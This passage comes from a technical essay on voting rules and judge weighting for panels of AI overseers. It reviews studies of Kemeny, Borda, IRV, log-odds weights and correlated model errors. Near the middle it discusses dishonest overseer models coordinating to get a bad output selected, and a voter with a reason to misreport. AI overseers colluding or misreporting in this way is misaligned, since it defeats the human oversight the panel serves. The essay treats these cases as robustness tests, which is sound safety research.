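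Kemeny did best on most of the question sets, but there is good reason to doubt that its lead over any method except IRV is meaningful. Kendall aggregation is mathematically equivalent to Kemeny when every ballot is complete, yet their scores differ by 0.02 to 0.04, probably because of missing ranks or different tie-breaks. On the four sets in the table, this difference is about 50% to 70% of Kemeny's lead over Borda. The paper also gives two sets of results for one collection of questions written by GPT-4. Kemeny beats Dodgson 0.37 to 0.31 in one and loses 0.44 to 0.45 in the other.

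The leaderboard is also an imperfect standard for individual questions. It gives one order for a whole subject, such as mathematics, but the best model overall may give a poor answer to a particular question. A panel that correctly ranked that answer low would get a lower score. Averaging Kemeny's rankings over all the questions in a set raised the correlation to between 0.71 and 0.94 on the five sets with published results. The number of questions may therefore matter more than which of the better methods is used.

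IRV's results need a different explanation, because it was as good as the other rules at picking one answer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Six ballots contain only six first places, so several models often have none. IRV then needs a tie-break to decide which of them to eliminate first, and the order of elimination determines the ranking. This makes IRV a poor way for a small panel to rank many outputs. The shortage of first places does not explain why the correlation was sometimes negative. That could come from the tie-break or an error in the code. IRV's reported average for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, is higher than the quartiles in the same table allow, so the table contains at least one mistake.

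*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared ranking by win rate with ranking by Kemeny on a question with no agreed correct answer. Language models repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, and each model's choices were used to rank the patient profiles by both methods. The two rankings were identical for most models and differed for three. The profile with the highest win rate was always also the Condorcet winner, so the choice of method affected only lower places.

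*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 methods for ranking 20 models on four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem 80 times. The ballots came from marked answers instead of judges, and placed the models that solved a problem above those that did not. The reference ranking was by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. Depending on the problem set, 19 to 34 of the other 71 methods gave exactly the same order. Some versions of minimax and Nanson's rule were among the methods that differed most from the reference, with rank correlations as low as 0.68 to 0.79.

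Much of this agreement follows from the form of the ballots. Suppose nine overseers pass or fail each output, and we assume each overseer prefers every output it passes to every output it fails. An overseer that passes both x and y, or neither, does not affect the margin between them, so the margin of x over y is the number of passes for x minus the number for y. Pairwise majorities therefore follow the number of passes and cannot form a cycle. Borda also gives the same order if tied outputs share their points equally. A developer who collects only passes and fails gains nothing by replacing approval with Borda or a Condorcet method based on margins. The minimax and Nanson versions that gave other orders presumably measured defeats differently or first converted the 80 attempts into a finer ranking for each problem.

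The amount of data mattered more than the choice among the better methods. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per problem, the best method's correlation with the reference ranking fell to between 0.78 and 0.86. On the hardest set, 21 methods tied for best at 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between attempts.

### Combining judges during training

Small differences between rules could matter more in training, because the model learns from whatever the rule rewards. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to write a rubric for marking each answer. A small judge, kept fixed during training, scores the answers using the rubric. With Qwen3-1.7B as the only judge, the trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks.

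Li, Xin and colleagues also trained the rubric writer with five small judges. A good rubric should lead the judges to score the better of two answers higher, and they tried three ways to turn the five judges' scores into a reward for the rubric:

- **Average margin.** The reward depends on the average difference between the two answers' scores, plus a bonus for a correctly formatted rubric.
- **Average margin and agreement.** This adds a smaller bonus when the judges agree about which answer is better.
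- **Votes and agreement.** The reward depends on the share of judges that score the better answer higher and on how much the judges agree.

They describe the resulting models as comparable in quality to the one trained with a single judge. They then tested how well two judges not used in training could use the rubrics. The table gives these judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which test whether a judge prefers the better response.

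| Training reward | Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | OLMo-3-7B, RewardBench 2 | OLMo-3-7B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 62.4% | 63.4% | 43.9% | 40.2% |
| Average margin | 61.2% | 62.6% | 38.3% | 38.0% |
| Average margin and agreement | 61.9% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Votes and agreement | 63.5% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

With OLMo-3-7B, only the version based on votes did better than the single-judge version. Both versions based on average margins did worse than the single-judge version on both tests. These results do not support the claim by Li, Xin and colleagues that all the versions with several judges consistently beat the single-judge version.

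Averaging scores from differently calibrated judges could explain this pattern. Suppose four judges score the better answer 0.1 higher than the other answer, while the fifth, which uses a wider range of scores, puts it 0.8 lower. The average margin is −0.08, so training penalises the rubric even though four of the five judges chose correctly. If votes were counted instead, the rubric would get credit for 80% of the judges. Calibration may also have contributed to the poor result that Liu and colleagues got by averaging two judges' scores.

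The experiment doesn't establish that calibration is the cause, because the version based on votes also left out the formatting bonus and weighted agreement differently. Training results also vary for other reasons. When Li, Xin and colleagues changed only the size of the single judge, the average on the twelve benchmarks was 67.9% with the smallest judge, then 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0% as the judge grew. There is no steady trend, so much of this variation may be chance. Confirming a difference of one or two points between voting rules would therefore require several training runs.

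### How the ballot changes the votes

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the kind of ballot mattered more than the voting rule. The researchers also asked each copy for numerical scores and selected the answer with the highest total. Accuracy with scores averaged 57.4% across all models and tests, about four percentage points lower than with any ranking rule. Smaller models accounted for most of the loss. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 53.1% with scores and about 71.7% with rankings. But Llama 3 70B did slightly better with scores than with any ranking rule on all three tests. A developer should therefore test which kind of ballot each overseer can use reliably.

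*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) used language models to represent 77 Chicago communities in a simulated referendum on transport policies. The prompts differed only in the voting instructions, which asked each model to rank five policies, approve five or approve any number. Ranking and approving five gave similar results. With unlimited approval, votes spread across more policies, including at least seven that no community chose under either of the other instructions, and leaned more towards lower taxes. The paper describes the results as broadly consistent across the three methods. But the difference matters to a developer who counts approvals as evidence of safety, because some options received support only when the prompt set no limit.

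Shorter rankings may be enough for some tasks. In a second experiment with six other models, *LLMs Judge Themselves* had each judge rank only three of the six answers, which gave three pairwise preferences per judge instead of 15. The answers were chosen so that the comparisons still linked all the models. Kemeny's agreement with the human leaderboard stayed about the same.

The order in which an overseer sees the options can also change its ballot. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies a theoretical voter who uses the first option as an anchor for judging the others. If this voter sees its favourite first, it approves nothing else, but it may approve more options if it starts with a weaker one. The paper proves that every approval rule has this problem unless it gives the same result whatever the ballots.

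Ranked ballots only partly protect a vote from the effects of presentation order. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) proves that presentation order cannot affect a ranking-based rule if and only if the rule uses only first choices. Plurality meets this condition, but Borda, IRV and Condorcet methods also use lower ranks, which the order can change. The proof assumes that a voter always ranks its true favourite first. Language models' bias towards certain positions can break this assumption, so presentation order may affect even plurality on an AI panel. Giving each overseer the options in a different random order would at least prevent the bias from favouring the same option on every ballot.

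### Are the differences larger than the noise?

In most of these comparisons, the differences between voting rules are hard to distinguish from chance. The main exceptions are forced approval of two answers, which did clearly worse than IRV, and full rankings produced by IRV. Borda's small disadvantage in Wang and colleagues' experiment may also be real. The standard deviations between runs in that experiment were mostly below one point on each set of questions, but a half-point difference between rules on a single set could still easily be chance.

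More complicated ways of counting votes have not produced much larger gains. Kohli recounted nine judges' votes on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy scored only 0.2 points higher than plurality, and a method that estimated the judges' error rates without knowing the correct answers scored 1.3 points lower.

Experimenters need many questions to detect such small effects. Suppose they count the same ballots under two rules, and on 3% of questions one rule is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy difference of half a percentage point at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 9,400 questions. With the 1,172 questions in ARC-Challenge, they would have the same chance only if the difference were about 1.4 points. Experimenters should therefore report how often the rules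 disagree and which one is right when they do, because overall accuracy also includes questions on which the rules agree, which provide no evidence about which rule is better.

A half-point improvement may still be worthwhile, since recounting the votes takes almost no effort. But a developer who picks the best of eight rules on a small set of questions will often pick one that came out ahead by luck. Testing the chosen rule on new questions would show whether the advantage is real.

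### Which experiments are missing?

Most of these panels were repeated samples or copies of one model, and Zhao and colleagues note that they tested no mixed panels. A better experiment would use overseers with different training, information or instructions, and would report how often no output was ranked first by a majority. Most of the models were also old by late 2026 standards. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains with GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that stronger models may benefit less from changing the rule on easy questions, but the differences could reappear on harder tasks.

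None of these experiments included overseers trying to get a bad output selected. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 copies with voters that submitted random rankings. Most rules kept their accuracy until there were about four such voters, and plurality held up unexpectedly well. But random ballots tend to cancel out, unlike dishonest ones, which would all support the same output. In Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark, one voter has a reason to misreport, but the benchmark measures whether that voter succeeds, not how much worse the panel's decisions become. An experimenter could measure that effect by replacing one to four saved ballots with the most damaging ones possible and recounting under each rule.

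Tests of minority warnings would need a different kind of task, because a multiple-choice test counts passing a dangerous answer the same as any other error. An experimenter could plant serious flaws in otherwise good outputs and give only two of nine overseers the information needed to notice them. The experimenter should report separately how many flawed outputs each rule passed and how many harmless ones it stopped. Adding near-copies of some outputs would also test protection against clones, which multiple-choice questions hardly test because their options are fixed and distinct.

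## How much can any rule recover when overseers share errors?

In the experiments above, counting the same ballots under a different voting rule usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. A panel's accuracy depends far more on whether its overseers make mistakes on the same questions. Voting corrects an error only if enough other overseers get that question right.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

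Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that an odd number of judges answer a question with two options, one of them correct. Each judge votes honestly and has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half, and their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of three or more judges is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

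On a panel of nine, the majority is right if at least five judges are. The binomial formula from the section on minority warnings gives this probability, where p is now each judge's accuracy.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 95% |

To see why larger panels do better, suppose two judges join a panel. They can change the result only if the panel was split by one vote and both side with the minority. In such a split, they correct a wrong decision with probability p² and spoil a right one with probability (1 − p)². One-vote majorities are right p/(1 − p) times as often as they are wrong, so the new judges correct p/(1 − p) decisions for each one they spoil. They therefore correct more decisions than they spoil when p is above one half. When p is below one half,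 extra judges make the panel less accurate, as the first row shows.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because it also requires every question to be equally difficult. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each judge gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. A single judge is then right 70% of the time. If nine judges err independently on each question, their majority gets almost every easy question right but only 38% of the hard ones. The panel's overall accuracy is 69%, slightly worse than one judge's.

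### Why Kemeny is the best guess at a true ranking

The jury theorem covers two options, and H. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that Kemeny's rule is its natural extension to longer lists. Suppose the outputs have a true order, and each overseer compares every pair and gets each comparison right with probability p, above one half, independently of the others. An overseer whose choices form a cycle repeats all its comparisons, so every ballot is a ranking.

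If the ballots contain N comparisons in total and a proposed ranking contradicts D of them, the likelihood of those ballots is proportional to

p^(N − D) (1 − p)^D.

This probability is largest when D, the number of contradicted comparisons, is smallest. Kemeny selects the ranking with the smallest D, so its ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed ballots most probable. On the panel of nine with a cycle from the first section, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 10 of the 27 comparisons and B, C, A contradicts 12. If overseers get 70% of comparisons right, the ballots are 5.4 times as probable under A, B, C as under B, C, A.

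The top output in the most likely ranking isn't always the output most likely to be best. In the earlier example, three raters rank the outputs ABC and two rank them BCA, and Kemeny gives the ranking ABC. If every true ranking was equally likely beforehand and raters get 70% of comparisons right, A has a 62% chance of being best and B has a 37% chance. But if they get only 55% right, B has a 44% chance and A has a 40% chance. When comparisons are barely better than guesses, the Borda winner is the output most likely to be best. A panel estimating a fact therefore has a statistical reason to use Kemeny for a full ranking, and sometimes a reason to use Borda for a single choice.

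### Weighting judges by their accuracy

Judges usually differ in accuracy, and an equal vote wastes what the developer knows about them. Suppose there are two options, equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If a judge with accuracy a votes for x, this multiplies the odds in favour of x by a/(1 − a). Independent judges' factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each vote should have the weight

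log(a/(1 − a)).

This is the log-odds of the judge's accuracy. It is 2.20 for a judge who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. At 30% it is −0.85, because a judge who is usually wrong gives evidence for the opposite answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to K options, where the weight is log((K − 1)a/(1 − a)). The paper proves that no other rule is more accurate if the judges' answers are independent given the right answer and the options appear in random order.

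Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and eight others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Under log-odds weights, the panel should overrule the best judge only if at least seven of the others disagree with it. This rule is right 90.3% of the time. A simple majority of the nine is right only 80% of the time, so a panel can do worse than its best member even when errors are independent.

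### The effective number of votes

Correlation reduces what each additional vote contributes. Record each judge's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of this number, assumed equal for every judge. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average of k judges' errors contains k terms equal to v and k(k − 1) terms that average rv, all divided by k². It is therefore

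v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The average of n independent errors would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

| Average correlation r | Effective votes from 9 judges | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column is 1/r. Four judges with a correlation of 0.1 have 3.1 effective votes, which is more than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.391 can have.

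The beta-binomial model from the section on minority warnings can be used to convert this into accuracy. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the majority is right 74% of the time, compared with 90% for independent judges. With an unlimited number of such correlated judges, the majority would be right only 75% of the time.

The effective number of votes measures variance, so it does not determine a panel's accuracy on its own. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the errors have a correlation of 0.30, which gives nine judges 2.7 effective votes. Yet the majority does slightly worse than a single judge, because the judges' errors are concentrated on questions most of them get wrong.

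### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli measured the correlation on a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. For RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

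To predict how independent judges would have done, Kohli grouped the items in the first three datasets by how much people disagreed about them. Kohli then simulated each judge making its usual kinds of mistakes in each group, independently of the other judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
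| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction on the datasets with human labels, and 7 points short on RewardBench. It matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse than the best judge on the others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

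Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Of the 51 items, 36 were among the third that divided people most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But contested labels can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' replies more random hardly changed the correlation on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

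### Why accuracy weights helped so little

Kohli then tried better ways to combine the votes and measured how much they closed the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Among methods that behaved consistently, Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, had the best result. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI.

Weighting each judge by its accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points, even though Kohli used the correct labels to calculate the weights. But this test is weak evidence about weighting in general. The nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so the weights were almost equal. The five weakest judges together had more weight than the four strongest, so the weights could not overturn even a five-to-four majority and could only settle the 11 ties. Log-odds weights calculated from the same accuracies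 could not have overturned such a majority either.

Kohli also tested weights that account for which judges make the same mistakes. These weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli excluded this method from the headline figure of 11% because its results were unstable. The weights depend on the correlations among all 36 pairs of judges, and small errors in estimating those correlations can have a large effect.

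A voting rule with good information about its judges can recover more than 11% of the gap. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of it on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Because this is also a weighting scheme, Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around the shortage of independent votes is too strong. However, no rule can select the correct label when no judge votes for it.

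### Shared errors in other models

The problem extends beyond these nine models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%.

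These baselines are a little too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If independent models split their wrong answers 60%, 20% and 20% among three options, two models that were both wrong would agree 44% of the time. This alone does not explain why some pairs of models agreed much more often than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore raise the panel's average accuracy while making its votes less independent.

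Shared errors also distort a judge's assessment of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and treated its answers as the correct ones, it overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It overrated models from its own company most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

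*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of small models that checked students' solutions against reference answers. It tried all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five most accurate judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. With 64,824 judgments per judge, the standard error was about 0.12 points, so this is effectively a tie, even though choosing the best of ten panels favors the panel. All five judges came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, so every panel had at least two judges from the same family. More varied panels might have gained more.

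*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger panel of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The panel's majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 scored by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This panel gave its 15 models equal votes, though some had accuracies as low as 0.577. If the models had kept their accuracies but made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore account for most of the shortfall from that figure, although removing weak models might have brought the panel closer to Gemini.

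Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. A correct minority vote helps only if something distinguishes it from a lucky guess.

### Learning whom to trust without labels

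Log-odds weights depend on each judge's accuracy, and measuring that normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often models agree with one another, which they call second-order information.

The idea is easiest to see with three independent judges and two options. Let x = 2a − 1, so that x is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If two judges agree on a share c of the questions, then 2c − 1 equals the product of their values of x. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 66% of the time, judges 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 agree 54% of the time. The products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Therefore

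x₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16/0.08) = 0.8,

and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The developer learns this without knowing a single correct answer.

Copies can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and judge 1's at only 66%. A method that learns from agreement can therefore overrate judges that share errors. This may be why Dawid-Skene, which also relies on agreement, did worse than plain voting on MNLI.

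Ai and colleagues fitted accuracies to all the agreement rates at once and tested the resulting weights on four models from different developers. The models chose the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), answered general knowledge questions (MMLU) and predicted which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN).

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weights learned without labels | Best single model |
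|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weights helped on all three tests, and the weighted vote beat the best model on two. It beat majority voting in nearly all of the 48 combinations of test and panel, with the largest gains for weaker models. However, when the researchers added a weaker relative of each of the original four models, the weighted vote scored lower on every test, falling from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback. Better weights reduced the harm from weak and related models but did not remove it.

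### Should a developer keep the weaker judges?

In theory, an extra judge never hurts, even if its errors are correlated with the others'. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves this for two measures of how accurate a probability is. A developer who knew how likely every pattern of votes was under each possible answer could ignore a judge that added nothing. In practice, those likelihoods are hard to estimate. Nine judges with two options can produce 512 patterns of votes, so even 1,000 labelled questions would give only about two examples per pattern on average. Any usable method must therefore make simplifying assumptions, which can give a weak judge too much influence.

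Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with small panels of the most accurate ones. On JudgeBench, the top three judges were right 80.3% of the time, while all 38 together were right 73.9%. Li then calibrated each panel, using labelled examples to adjust its stated probabilities, and measured its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The full panel had a lower log loss than the top three and the top five on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, its log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five.

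One good reason to doubt this result is that calibration also raised the accuracy of plain majority voting on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Calibration only converts a panel's vote score into a probability, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. The jump would make sense if almost every comparison in the data had the same correct label, because calibration could then learn to predict that label whatever the judges said. If so, the differences in log loss would show little about whether weak judges help.

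In Li's results before calibration, removing weak judges clearly improved accuracy, which fits the rest of the evidence better. A developer who needs probabilities, for example to decide which outputs a human should review, may still have reason to keep more judges. But that needs testing on data where the correct answer varies between the two options.

### Is the best single judge a fair comparison?

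These results conflict less than they appear to, because they compare a panel with different alternatives. Kohli's panel rarely beat its best member, but a developer does not know in advance which judge that is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI. A developer who chose Sonnet because of its SNLI results would have got 68.3% accuracy on MNLI, 3.7 points less than with the panel. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

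A modest number of labels can change this. Suppose one judge is four points more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions. If a developer tests both on 50 labelled questions and keeps the higher scorer, they will pick the better judge about 77% of the time. With 200 questions, this rises to about 93%. Choosing among nine similar judges takes more labels, but a wrong choice loses less accuracy because the judges are almost equally good.

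A panel with equal votes is a reasonable default when the developer has no labels and no strong reason to trust one model. With a few hundred labels from the same task, the best single judge becomes a serious alternative, and it costs less to run. The developer should then choose the panel only if it beats that judge on questions that were not used to choose either one.

### Looking at reasons when votes are not enough

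Ballots omit the overseers' reasoning, which may show that a minority is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such reasoning to settle disagreements. The system splits each model's solution into steps and merges equivalent steps, so the solutions form a tree. Where branches separate, another model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained this model on examples with known answers so that it would not simply follow the larger group.

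Across four systems of cooperating models and four benchmarks, this method was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 82% on AMC (competition mathematics). Majority voting scores zero on such questions by definition. Asking a language model to judge the complete solutions did no better than majority voting overall, so the benefit probably came from focusing on the point of disagreement.

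Yang and colleagues used small, older models on mathematics, which is unusually easy to check step by step. The auditing model could also share the majority's misconception. Still, the gain from auditing was larger than most gains from reweighting votes, because the auditor had information that was not in the ballots.

### Choosing overseers that make different mistakes

Duplicate overseers give one model extra weight, even if the developer never decided it deserved any. Suppose nine overseers are each right 70% of the time, but three are exact copies of one another and the other six are independent. The majority is right 82% of the time. Removing two of the copies raises that to 87%, even though only seven overseers remain. If five of the nine are copies, they decide every vote, and the panel is only as accurate as one overseer. This happens even when the copies are honest and don't deliberately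 coordinate.

A developer can correct for duplicate overseers by splitting weight among them. Three exact copies should share one vote. If three overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and are independent of everyone else's, the three together count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.36 effective votes, or about 0.45 each.

An overseer's developer is a poor guide to which other overseers share its errors. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the least similar was Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven developers, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. Removing Gemini from the full panel raised accuracy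 by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges raised it by less.

It is better to measure errors on the task itself. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized with about 200 to 300 labelled items. A developer could start with the most accurate overseer, repeatedly add whichever candidate improves the panel most, and stop when none helps. The final panel then needs a test on new items, as a chosen voting rule does. There is little reason to begin with a large panel, since five of Kohli's judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, 90% of what all nine provided.

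The developer should aim to improve the panel's decisions, not just increase the effective number of votes. Nine overseers that flip coins have nine effective votes, but their majority is right only half the time. A new overseer needs to be right on questions the others get wrong.

Giving overseers different information seems more promising than rewording their prompts. One might run the code, another look up the cited sources, and a third check the answer without seeing the others' reasoning. Human reviewers may help too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew those labels at random from the 100 people's responses to each item, so the estimate leaves out any habits that particular reviewers share. It is still unknown whether specialised models or mixed panels of people and models would reach similar figures.
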